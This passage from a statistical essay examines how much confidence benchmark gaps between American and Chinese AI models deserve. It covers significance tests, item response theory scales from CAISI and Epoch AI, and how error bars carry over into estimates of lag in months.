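Four of the nine gaps are significant at 5%, and three remain significant after Holm's correction. The gap on SWE-Bench Verified is no longer significant because its p-value of 0.034 is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/6, or about 0.008. GPT-5.5 still scored higher on all nine tests. If the models were equally capable, the same model would score higher on all nine only about once in 256 cases.

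Whether the gap on SWE-Bench Verified is significant depends on details that CAISI has not published. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the p-value falls to 0.003 and the gap remains significant after the correction. If clustering by repository widens the error by a factor of 1.5, as the survey formula suggests for a single score, the p-value rises to 0.16. With both adjustments, it is about 0.05. Pairing the results would also make the GPQA gap significant before the correction, with a p-value of 0.02, but not after it.

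The ratio of 13.6 overstates the certainty of the ExploitBench gap, because flags for the same vulnerability are not independent. If each model captured all or none of the flags for every vulnerability, the ratio would fall to 1.9. The correct ratio is somewhere between the two, so the gaps on CTF-Archive and PortBench are probably the most secure.

The standard errors CAISI printed for the three mathematics tests are also too small to use for claims about mathematical ability. For GLM-5.2, CAISI printed 0.8 points on OTIS-AIME 2025, 1.4 on PUMaC 2024 and 1.0 on SMT 2025. With one attempt per problem, the standard errors would be 2.1, 2.8 and 1.9. The printed values are consistent with pooling answers from seven runs of OTIS-AIME and four runs of each of the other two tests, and pooling understates the error for new problems.

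Correcting this wouldn't change the count, because larger errors would only weaken three gaps that already fail. But it would change the OTIS-AIME result, which looks nearly significant because GPT-5.5's perfect score has a printed error of zero. Over seven runs, the gap would be three wrong answers by GLM-5.2 out of 210. An exact test gives this gap a p-value of 0.25, even if all 210 answers are independent.

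Repeating the calculation for the other models in CAISI's table shows how much the result depends on the choice of rival. V4 Pro has only seven usable tests, because CAISI gives no ExploitBench score for it and no error for its CTF-Archive score.

| GLM-5.2 compared with | Tests | Significant at 5% | Significant after Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 9 | 5 | 4 |
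| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

All the significant gaps favor the American model. GLM-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond and two of the mathematics tests, but none of those leads is significant. CAISI's data show that three American models were ahead of GLM-5.2 at software and hacking tasks, but not that GLM-5.2 was ahead of V4 Pro on these seven tests.

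### Neighbours on a leaderboard

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are close rivals, and leads between close rivals rarely pass a statistical test. Several studies have counted how many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard do pass, but their criteria differ, so the counts are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Test and models | Neighbouring gaps that pass | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drozdov and colleagues | 413 legal questions, 13 models | 2 of 12 | McNemar's test |
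| Zhou and colleagues | 99 programming problems, 16 models | 3 of 15 | Paired bootstrap |
| Messing | Terminal-Bench 2.0, 17 models | 4 of 16, or none after allowing for scaffolds | Confidence intervals |
| Ayyagari | Open-ended questions marked by AI graders, 10 models | 3 to 5 of 9 | Paired, same order in 95% of resamples |
| *ExpertCrowd-SWE* | 100 software tasks, 7 models | 3 of 6 | Paired tests |
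| Kotawala | MMLU-Pro, 12,032 questions, top 10 models | 5 of 9, or 3 after allowing for subjects | Enough questions for an 80% chance of detection |
| Chandrahas | MMLU, 9 models from 2024 and earlier | 5 of 8 | Unpaired test with Holm's correction |

Altogether, about a third of the gaps pass. The count for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* comes from its finding that the seven models form four distinct tiers. Chandrahas had only published accuracies and reconstructed the right and wrong answers from them, so a paired test might have found more significant gaps. Kotawala requires a gap of 2.8 standard errors, which is stricter than the 1.96 required for ordinary significance.

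A low count of significant leads partly reflects how crowded the leaderboard is, as Ayyagari points out. The 13 models on *Legal Research Bench* span 30.3 points, so the average gap between neighbours is 2.5 points, but a gap must be around 4 points to be significant in a paired test. Adding models within the same range shrinks the average gap without making the test less precise.

An unresolved lead can reverse when someone repeats the test. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on 60 hardware design tasks that involve writing code for computer chips. In a pilot with three runs per model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly higher average than its Opus 4.8. When Bhadra repeated the study with three runs and a higher limit on output length, Opus averaged 46.2 and Sonnet 45.0. The standard deviations between runs were 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the second study's 1.2-point gap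 is only about 0.6 standard errors.

The change in output limit is a possible cause, but probably not the main one. In separate single runs at the lower limit, neither model failed a task for lack of output. The limit mattered far more for GPT-5, which returned no usable code on 22 of the 60 tasks at the lower limit and moved from fifth place to first at the higher one. GPT-5's final lead over Opus was 1.8 points, about one standard deviation of Opus's scores across runs, and Bhadra declines to call first place resolved.

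Even when most gaps between neighbouring models are not significant, the gap between two developers can be, because their best models may be several ranks apart. On *Legal Research Bench*, the best American model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 42.9%, and the best Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came fourth with 31.2%. That gap is 3.5 standard errors even without pairing, so the American lead is significant, although 10 of the 12 gaps between neighbours are not. On Zhou and colleagues' programming problems, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 came third, and its 2.7-point deficit to the leader was not significant. Whether the leading country's advantage is significant therefore depends on the benchmark.

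### Gaps stated in percent

In 2026 the press often reported the gap between American and Chinese models as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave 6% for June, down from 9% in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Both took their figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm.

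The underlying scores come from LiveBench, a benchmark that covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and instruction following. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the October report, lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash in sixth place with 81.1 and the best Anthropic model with 83.4. The gap is 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score, which rounds to the reported 3%.

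A gap that small may well be noise. For two models near these scores with a correlation of 0.5, a 2.3-point gap becomes significant at about 1,100 questions, or 2,100 without pairing. LiveBench began in 2024 with roughly 1,000 questions. It averages over categories and gives partial credit for some answers, which would move the threshold somewhat, but a 3% gap is at best near the edge of significance.

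Month-to-month changes are even harder to establish. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of a paired gap would be about 1.5%, and that of a change between two such gaps about 2%. The fall from 9% in May to 6% in June is 1.4 times that second error, so chance could explain it. The fall from 15% to 3% over the year is almost six times the same error and very unlikely to be noise. Chinese models did get closer on LiveBench in 2026, but the data aren't precise enough to show by how much in a given month.

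The percentage also depends on how one expresses the gap. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points and the Anthropic model lost 16.6, so by the same scores the Chinese model made about 14% more errors. A single percentage for the gap between two countries mostly depends on which tests it includes. By Bloomberg Intelligence's method, GLM-5.2's gap to GPT-5.5 in CAISI's July table is 1% on each of the three mathematics tests, 7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 47% on ExploitBench and PortBench.

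Another widely quoted figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. According to China Daily, the index put the best American model 2.7% ahead as of March and described the gap as "effectively closed". The previous year's index calculated such gaps from ratings on the voting site Chatbot Arena, so the 2.7% is probably a percentage of an Arena rating.

If so, the percentage has no meaning, because the zero point of an Arena rating is arbitrary. Leading models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all predicted win rates unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6%. A 40-point lead means that people prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56% of the time.

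Unlike the LiveBench gap, this one is probably not noise. About 600 direct votes between the two models would be enough to detect a 56% preference four times out of five, and the leading models on the site typically collect thousands of votes. But calling the gap "effectively closed" means the models are equivalent within some margin, so the claim holds only if a 56% to 44% split in preferences is too small to matter.

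## Error bars on combined capability scores

Most lag estimates start from a combined score, because no single benchmark covers all of a model's abilities or stays hard for long. A combined score draws on hundreds or thousands of questions, so its error bar can be narrow. How to interpret that error bar depends on whether the tester treated the answers to particular questions or the scores on whole benchmarks as subject to chance.

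### CAISI's capability scale

In CAISI's version of item response theory, model i has a capability θᵢ and question j has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the question is:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model whose capability θ equals a question's difficulty δ solves it half the time. In general, its odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same question, δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities, whether the question is easy or hard. This lets one number describe each model. Statisticians call this formula the one-parameter model because questions differ only in difficulty.

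On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten, so one unit of θ is about 174 points. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the fitted scores imply that Opus 4.6 succeeds 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

CAISI gives equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. The one-parameter model ranks two AI models that answered the same questions by their weighted share of correct answers. For the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May 2026 table, that share is 83% for GPT-5.5, 71% for Opus 4.6 and 63% for V4 Pro. The fit matters more when AI models have answered different questions, because it must then account for how hard each one's questions were.

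The four published scores, with 95% intervals, are 1260 ± 28 for GPT-5.5, 999 ± 27 for Opus 4.6, 800 ± 28 for V4 Pro and 749 ± 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The table shows the results of the unpaired formula for all six pairs.

| Pair | Gap in points | 95% interval for the gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini | 511 | 457 to 565 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro | 460 | 420 to 500 | 14 |
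| GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 | 261 | 222 to 300 | 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini | 250 | 197 to 303 | 4.2 |
| Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro | 199 | 160 to 238 | 3.1 |
| V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | −3 to 105 | 1.3 |

The intervals are narrow enough to distinguish five of the six pairs of models. The exception is V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, whose difference has a p-value of 0.06. V4 Pro may well be slightly better, since it scored higher on six of the eight benchmarks they share and tied on the other two. CAISI called the two scores similar and used GPT-5.4 mini as the reference for its cost comparison, but the data are also consistent with V4 Pro having 1.8 times GPT-5.4 mini's odds of solving a given task.

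GPT-5.4 mini has the widest interval of the four models, likely in part because its results are missing an entire domain. It is the only one of the four without a score on ARC-AGI-2, the abstract reasoning test, because of technical problems with the run.

### Resampling questions or resampling benchmarks

CAISI does not explain how it calculated the intervals, but the one for GPT-5.5 is about as wide as it would be if each question were an independent piece of evidence and nothing else varied. The formula for the standard error of ability, 1/√(np(1 − p)), extends to several tests if their values of np(1 − p) are added up. For GPT-5.5, these values total about 144 across the six tests with published question counts. That gives a standard error of 14 points and an interval of ±28, the same as the published one. The match is partly luck, since the other three tests would narrow the interval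 and differences in difficulty within each test would widen it.

Such an interval accounts for chance in which questions a model answers correctly, but not for the choice of benchmarks, which seems to matter much more. The next table converts the scores on six benchmarks into gaps on CAISI's scale, using 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two models' odds. It leaves out the three saturated mathematics tests.

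| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 ahead of V4 Pro by | Opus 4.6 ahead of V4 Pro by |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive | 286 | 103 |
| PortBench | 262 | 112 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 258 | 120 |
| GPQA Diamond | 170 | 20 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 70 | 48 |
| FrontierScience | 48 | −18 |
| Average | 182 | 64 |

All the gaps in the first column are smaller than the overall gap of 460 points. The main reason is probably that average scores understate differences in ability. For example, two models might both solve the easiest third of a test, both fail the hardest third, and solve 25% and 75% of the rest. Their odds of solving a question in the middle third differ ninefold, a gap of about 380 points, but their overall scores of 42% and 58% correspond to a gap of only 117 points. A fit to individual questions recovers more of the true difference. The overall fit also used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, more than the table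 shows.

The spread within each column matters more here than the level. If these six benchmarks were a random sample of all the benchmarks a tester might reasonably choose, the average gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would have a standard error of 42 points, or 23% of the gap. The published intervals imply a standard error of 20 points on a gap of 460, or 4%. GPT-5.5 is still clearly ahead under the larger error, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

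Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro is far less certain than the published intervals suggest. The lead is about ten standard errors based on those intervals, but 2.8 in the table above, which is only just significant with six benchmarks. Opus 4.6 also scored higher on just five of the nine benchmarks. It would still lead overall on almost any new set of questions from the same benchmarks, but might not on a new set of benchmarks.

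The choice of weights has a similar effect. If the nine benchmarks were weighted equally, instead of the domains, Opus 4.6's lead over V4 Pro in the weighted share of correct answers would fall from 7.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Weighting domains equally also gives individual questions very unequal influence. A wrong answer on OTIS-AIME lowers the combined score as much as 11 failed repairs on SWE-Bench Verified.

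One reasonable objection to resampling benchmarks is that CAISI chose the five domains on purpose, so a resample that left out hacking would estimate something different from what CAISI set out to measure. Resampling within each domain would avoid this, but hacking and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark in the table. Even so, as with the choice of questions, a claim about which country's models are better in general needs the wider interval.

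### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI usually has no results for single questions, so its index starts from the average score on each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method, in which the expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which is steep if small differences in capability change the score a lot. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. To go from an expected 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, an older version of ARC-AGI-2, and about 35 more on WeirdML. Ten ECI points therefore multiply the odds of success by about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML, so the effect of an ECI gap on the odds depends on the benchmark.

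Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible combinations, by minimising the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the rest, much as pupils who sat two exams make it possible to tell which exam was harder. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

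Epoch AI used a bootstrap to estimate uncertainty in its comparison of open-weight and closed models. The computer draws N scores with replacement from a table of N benchmark scores, so some appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It then refits the whole index to this new table and records every model's value. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of a model's values form a 90% interval.

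This bootstrap captures uneven performance across benchmarks, which resampling questions would miss. If a model is good at coding and poor at vision, its value will vary with which of its scores are drawn, and its interval will be wide. But the scores are drawn separately for each model, so one refit may leave out GPT-5.5's score on a benchmark and keep Kimi K2.6's. Drawing whole benchmarks would drop both scores together, which would show directly how much the gap between the two models depends on the choice of benchmarks.

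A bootstrap of scores also depends on how the tester divides up the tests. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it roughly double the weight, even though the answers are the same. The bootstrap would also treat the two halves as separate evidence, so the interval would be too narrow. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists FrontierMath four times among the 59 benchmarks in the current fit, with an old and a new version of each of two groups of problems.

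### Wide intervals and a precise average gap

In Epoch AI's data up to 28 May 2026, GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open-weight model, has an ECI of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The intervals overlap, and if the two errors were independent, the 6.6-point gap would have a 90% interval from about −1 to 14, so GPT-5.5's lead would not be statistically significant. Yet the average gap between open-weight and closed models over the same five months is 8 points, with a 90% interval of only 7 to 11.

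Pairing explains part of the difference. Both models' intervals reach about 8 points above the estimate but only about 3 below it, and the intervals of other recent models have a similar shape. This suggests that the refits often move all the recent models together, for example when a draw leaves out scores that fix the top of the scale. A shared movement widens each model's interval but cancels when two models' values from the same refit are subtracted. Epoch AI keeps the pairing when it tests whether a follower has caught up with an earlier leader.

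Averaging over the 148 days from 1 January to 28 May explains the rest, but it reduces noise less than averaging 148 independent gaps would, because the same two models usually lead their groups for weeks. Epoch AI's table has five closed models leading during that time, from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, and four open-weight models, from DeepSeek-V3.2 to Kimi K2.6. The daily gap between the two leaders averages 8.1 points, which matches the published figure. Weighted by days in the lead, this average reduces noise about as much as averaging four independent closed models and three independent open-weight ones.

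A simple model can separate the two effects. Suppose each recent model's error has a part shared by all of them and an independent part with standard deviation u. The standard error is then u√2, or 1.41u, for a paired gap between two models and about 0.76u for the average gap over the five months. The published interval of 7 to 11 implies a standard error of 1.2, so u is about 1.6 points. The table shows how this affects the interval.

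| Estimate | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| One gap, ignoring pairing | about 15 points |
| One gap, paired | about 7.5 points |
| Average gap over five months, paired | 4 points |

Pairing and averaging each cut the width roughly in half. The paired interval for GPT-5.5's lead over Kimi K2.6 would run from about 3 to 10 points, so the lead is probably significant even though the two models' intervals overlap. These figures are approximate because the published limits are rounded and some pairs of models surely share more error than others. The interval of 7 to 11 applies only to the average over the period and is too narrow for the gap on any particular day.

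Epoch AI's analysis of the frontier's growth has much narrower intervals than its data on open-weight and closed models, even for the same models. For o3, the 90% interval is 145.3 to 148.5 in the growth analysis and 144.2 to 154.3 in the other data. A difference of this kind would arise if the narrower intervals excluded the shared movement. Readers who take an interval from one table and a score from the other can easily misjudge what is significant.

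### The current method

Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, using broad priors for every capability, difficulty and slope. This gives a 90% credible interval, which, unlike a confidence interval, has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model and its priors are right.

In this version, each benchmark has its own noise level, σ_b, the standard deviation of scores around the index's prediction when the expected score is 50%. The noise shrinks towards the ends of the scale and is 0.6σ_b at an expected score of 90%. It includes everything that makes a score differ from the prediction, such as an unusual skill, a different setup or the limited number of questions. CAISI's published intervals seem to leave most of this out.

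The central starting value for σ_b is about 10 percentage points. With that much noise, an ECI estimate from one score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and 5 points on one as shallow as WeirdML. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, and four scores on benchmarks like WeirdML would give a 90% interval of roughly ±4 points.

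This version fixes the scale to two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, in every draw, so their scores have no uncertainty. GPT-5's interval was 11 points wide in the May data and now has zero width. Other models' intervals now describe their position relative to the anchors, so much of the movement that models share across draws should disappear from them.

None of these intervals accounts for the effect of later changes to the data. Epoch AI warns that values "may shift slightly" when it adds models and benchmarks, but some shifts are large. In Epoch AI's earlier fit, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, the July 2025 version of Kimi K2 had an ECI of 134.9. In the May 2026 data, with the same anchors, it has an ECI of 140.6 and an interval from 137.2 to 147.3, which excludes the earlier value. The 5.7-point increase is more than two-thirds of the average gap between open-weight and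 closed models.

### A score from one benchmark

In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI rated Kimi K3's hacking ability on a scale built from several benchmarks, but hosting constraints allowed only a few tests, and the rating came from ExploitBench alone. They warned that Kimi K3's interval was wider than the others because ExploitBench has only 41 tasks.

The width of the interval again depends on how independent ExploitBench's flags are. If all 656 were independent, the 95% interval at Kimi K3's score of 32% would be about ±28 points on the capability scale, as narrow as the one for GPT-5.5's overall score. If the flags for each vulnerability were always captured or missed together, it would be ±114 points. Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on this test is 8 percentage points, or about 70 points on the capability scale, so it could be anywhere from clearly significant to well within the noise.

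Even the right interval for 41 tasks would not account for the hacking skills those tasks don't test. The other models' ratings also drew on tests of other skills. The one-parameter statistical model assumes that, apart from chance, an AI model's success at building exploits for V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, predicts its success at those other skills. If a developer had concentrated on exploits, its model's rating would be too high, and the interval would not reflect the error. Epoch AI has a stricter rule for its own single-domain scores, normally requiring at least two benchmarks in the domain on which the model scores between 5% and 95%.

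A wider interval is still better than leaving the model out or reporting its score with no interval. UK AISI and CAISI also had separate evidence consistent with the score. In the 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

### When item response theory is reliable

Psychologists developed item response theory for exams with many pupils and relatively few questions, whereas AI testing has few models and many questions. CAISI's fit covers 35 models and more than a thousand questions, so each question's difficulty is estimated from at most 35 results. The standard error of the difficulty is at least 59 points on CAISI's scale, even for the most informative questions, which about half the models solve. If all 35 models solve a question, the data show only that it is easy, not how easy.

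Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, studied how much this matters. They took question characteristics and the spread of model capabilities from six widely used benchmarks and simulated tables of right and wrong answers under three common versions of item response theory. Because they had generated the data, they knew the true values and could check how well each estimation method recovered them. They ran 18,000 combinations of conditions with four methods:

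- Marginal maximum likelihood, the classical method, which assumes a distribution for the capabilities and finds the question parameters that make the answers most probable.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible sets of values and is accurate but slow.
- Variational inference, which replaces that sampling with a faster approximation.
- A neural network with one branch for models and one for questions. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, introduced this method and applied it to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks.

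The classical methods could be too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but their rankings and estimates of question characteristics could be unreliable when there were few models or when the models' capabilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI testing, where a tester may have a few dozen models, many of them bunched near the frontier. Jiang and colleagues therefore argue for checking the number of models and the spread of their capabilities before trusting a fit, and for choosing an estimation method that suits both.

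The simulations are in one respect a best case, because the simulated answers followed item response theory and real answers may not. Jiang and colleagues' results show how well the methods estimate capability when the theory is true, and any failure of the theory adds further error.

CAISI avoids some of these problems. It uses the version with the fewest parameters, so it doesn't have to estimate a slope for each question from 35 results. It also compares models by overall capability, which averages over many imprecise difficulty estimates. CAISI gives simplicity and predictive performance as its reasons. Epoch AI fits 59 benchmarks instead of thousands of questions, which keeps the slow but accurate method practical.

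Testers can also check a fit directly. In the one-parameter model, a stronger AI model is more likely than a weaker one to solve any given question. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) ranks AI models by their success rate and questions by how many models solve them, then measures how often the real answers break the expected order. Some violations happen by chance, but a high rate suggests that one capability score per AI model isn't enough. The paper also checks whether the sampling has settled, meaning that several independent runs of the sampler agree and each contains enough effectively independent draws. Epoch AI requires similar checks for every fit. These sampling checks test whether the computation worked, not whether the statistical model suits the data.

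### One number for many skills

One number captures ability roughly, and the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues compared predicted with actual scores and found that the index explained on average 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-Bench Verified but fell short on GeoBench, an image-based benchmark where Google's Gemini models beat theirs. An earlier analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. The first is close to the index, and the second separates models that are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics from the others.

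These patterns matter for comparisons between countries because developers specialise. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trails it by 14 to 17 points on tests of hacking, abstract reasoning and translating programs. The 199-point gap between them is an average over these differences, and the weights determine which count most. More questions would narrow the confidence interval around that average, but the average would not describe either model any better.

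The version of the theory also affects what the score means. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different capability values if their mistakes fall on questions with different slopes. CAISI's one-parameter model gives them the same value if they answered the same questions, but on Epoch AI's scale, where the benchmarks have different slopes, two AI models with the same average score can get different values.

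Question-level results would let outsiders check all this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends item factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that models tend to get right or wrong together. It can reveal whether a benchmark measures the intended skill or something irrelevant, such as answer formatting or questions that leaked into the training data. Outsiders could also compute one confidence interval by resampling questions and another by resampling whole benchmarks, then compare the two. Published averages only allow resampling of whole benchmarks.

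## From a score gap to a lag in months: how the error carries over

The error bars so far are in points or percent. To get a lag in months, a tester also needs the score history of the leading models. Testers commonly either divide the gap by how fast the frontier score has been rising or find the date when a past leader had the follower's score. The same error in points can become half a month or several months, depending on the method.

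### Dividing the gap by the frontier's speed

If the frontier rises along a straight line with slope b, and a follower is G points below that line, the lag is:

L = G / b

Dividing the 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models by a slope of 14 points a year gives a lag of 6.9 months. At the same slope, the gap's 90% interval of 7 to 11 points becomes 6.0 to 9.4 months.

This treats the slope as exact. When both numbers have errors, their relative errors combine roughly like this:

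(SE_L / L)² ≈ (SE_G / G)² + (SE_b / b)² − 2 cov(G, b) / (G b)

The last term is the covariance, which measures whether the errors in the gap and the slope tend to go in the same direction. They usually do if the tester measures the gap from the trend line. A line that is too steep also puts today's frontier too high, which makes both the gap and the slope too large. Part of the error then cancels when the gap is divided by the slope, so leaving out the covariance overstates the error in the lag.

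Epoch AI fitted its slope to the 13 reasoning models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. An ordinary least-squares fit gives 14.2 points a year with a standard error of about 0.6, or 4%. The gap's standard error is about 1.2 points, or 15%. Because the formula squares the relative errors, the slope's error adds little, and the 90% interval widens only from 6.0–9.4 months to about 5.9–9.5. The regression treats the 13 scores as exact, so 0.6 is probably too low, but even doubling it widens the interval only to 5.5–9.6 months.

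It matters more whether the gap and the slope come from the same version of the index. The 8-point gap comes from data up to May 2026, and the 14-point slope from data that Epoch AI downloaded in September. Between OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the frontier rose by 12.3 points a year in the May data and 14.1 in the September data. Dividing the 8-point gap by the May slope gives a lag of 7.8 months, almost a month more than the September slope gives.

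GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 also changed, from 7.8 points in May to 10.7 in September, although both models stayed the same. If the gap and the slope come from the same version of the data, Kimi K2.6 was 7.6 months behind in the May version and 9.1 months behind in the September version. Dividing the May gap by the September slope gives 6.6 months, which is lower than both.

A single slope also averages over changes of pace. Between October 2025 and April 2026 the frontier rose by 11.4 points, or 21 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap corresponds to a lag of only 4.6 months. The frontier then rose by less than one point up to mid-August. It would be wrong to choose such a short window because it gives a convenient number, but a lag of a few months depends on how fast the frontier rose in those months, and the long-run slope may be a poor estimate of that rate.

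### When the slope is too uncertain for the simple formula

The formula for relative errors gives a symmetric interval, but errors in the slope affect the lag asymmetrically. The lag doubles if the true slope is half the estimate, but only halves if the true slope is twice the estimate. This makes little difference when the slope is well known, but when it isn't, the upper end of the interval can be far too low.

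Fieller's interval avoids the problem by testing possible lags without dividing G by b. It contains every lag L for which G − bL is not significantly different from zero. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of G − bL is √(SE_G² + L² SE_b²). The table compares the two methods for a gap of 8 points with a standard error of 1.2 and a slope of 14 points a year.

| Standard error of the slope | Simple 95% interval, months | Fieller's 95% interval, months |
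|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 to 9.0 | 4.8 to 9.0 |
| 2.5 | 3.7 to 10.0 | 4.3 to 11.3 |
| 5 | 1.7 to 12.1 | 3.6 to 23.3 |
| 7.5 | −0.6 to 14.3 | 3.1 or more, with no upper limit |

In the last row, the slope is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the data are consistent with a flat frontier. If the frontier is flat, a follower moving at the frontier's past pace may never catch up. The interval should therefore be unlimited, rather than the 14.3 months given by the simple formula.

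A common rule of thumb is that the simple formula is good enough if the slope is at least about nine standard errors from zero. Epoch AI's slope is more than 20 standard errors from zero by the regression's estimate, and about 11 if the true error is twice that estimate. Testers should use Fieller's interval when the history is short, for example on a new hacking or robotics benchmark where only four or five models have held the record.

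### CAISI's band around its trend line

CAISI shows the uncertainty of its trend in a different way. In its July 2026 charts it shaded a 95% Working–Hotelling band around each country's trend line, which it fitted to record-setting models from o1 onwards. Holbrook Working and Harold Hotelling published the method in 1929. At date t, the band is:

line(t) ± √(2F) × s × √(1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

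Here n is the number of models, s is their typical distance from the line, t̄ is their average release date and F is the 95% point of the F distribution with 2 and n − 2 degrees of freedom. The band widens towards both ends of the data, because a small error in the slope moves the line most there.

The Working–Hotelling band has 95% coverage for the whole line at once, while an ordinary confidence band has it only at one date chosen beforehand. The Working–Hotelling band therefore needs a larger multiplier, √(2F), which is 2.8 with 13 models, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary band. CAISI explains that a straight trend that leaves the shaded region at any point is rejected at the 95% level. Readers can therefore compare any number of followers against the same band.

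A lag can be read off such a chart with a horizontal line at the follower's score. The dates where the line enters and leaves the band are the limits for when the trend reached that score. (With the ordinary band, this gives exactly Fieller's interval for the date.) CAISI's charts don't come with the numbers needed to do this precisely, but Epoch AI's 13 record-setting models give a rough idea of the band's width. Their Working–Hotelling band is ±0.9 points (0.8 months of progress) in the middle of the period and ±1.6 points (1.4 months) in June 2026.

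The band covers only the position of the line. The follower's score has an error too, and CAISI draws it separately as an error bar. The two combine in a simple way:

SE_L = √(SE_follower² + SE_line²) / b

SE_line is the standard error of the line at the date it reached the follower's score, and this version needs no covariance term. In Epoch AI's September data, DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.2, with a 90% interval from 147.5 to 151.2. The line reached 149.2 in July 2025, about 9.2 months before V4 Pro's release. V4 Pro's standard error is 1.15 points and the line's is 0.33, which gives a 90% interval of 7.6 to 10.9 months for the lag. Most of that width comes from the uncertainty in V4 Pro's score.

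Neither of these errors includes the scatter of individual models around the trend line. Epoch AI includes it in a 90% prediction interval for the next model to set a record. To compute the interval, Epoch AI refitted the index 500 times on resampled data, drew a new trend line each time and added the scatter of the models around that line. On 9 June 2026 the interval ran from 158.9 to 166.9, a width of 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress. The textbook formula, which treats the scores as exact, gives an interval only 4.6 points wide, so uncertainty in the scores accounts for a large part of the difference.

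The narrow band is for estimating when the trend passed a certain level, and the wide band is for predicting a particular model's score. Neither accounts for the possibility that progress doesn't follow a straight line.

### How many months 28 points are worth on CAISI's scale

CAISI's 8-month lag for V4 Pro allows a similar conversion. V4 Pro scored 800, and CAISI matched it with GPT-5, so GPT-5 should also score near 800. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5, which scored 1260, on 23 April 2026. The frontier rose by about 460 points in 8.5 months, or about 54 points a month.

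The ±28-point uncertainty in V4 Pro's score corresponds to ±0.5 months, and the ±40-point uncertainty in its gap to GPT-5.5 corresponds to ±0.7 months. If this were the only error, CAISI could have reported a lag of 8 months, plus or minus three weeks.

Another source of error is that the frontier did not rise evenly. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, scored 999. If it was close to the best model at that time, the frontier rose by about 33 points a month before February and about 100 a month afterwards. V4 Pro's score is in the slower part, where 40 points correspond to 1.2 months.

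GPT-5's score also has an error, and CAISI's evaluation says only that the two models perform "similarly". A true difference of 50 points between them would be hard to notice and would move the lag by one to one and a half months.

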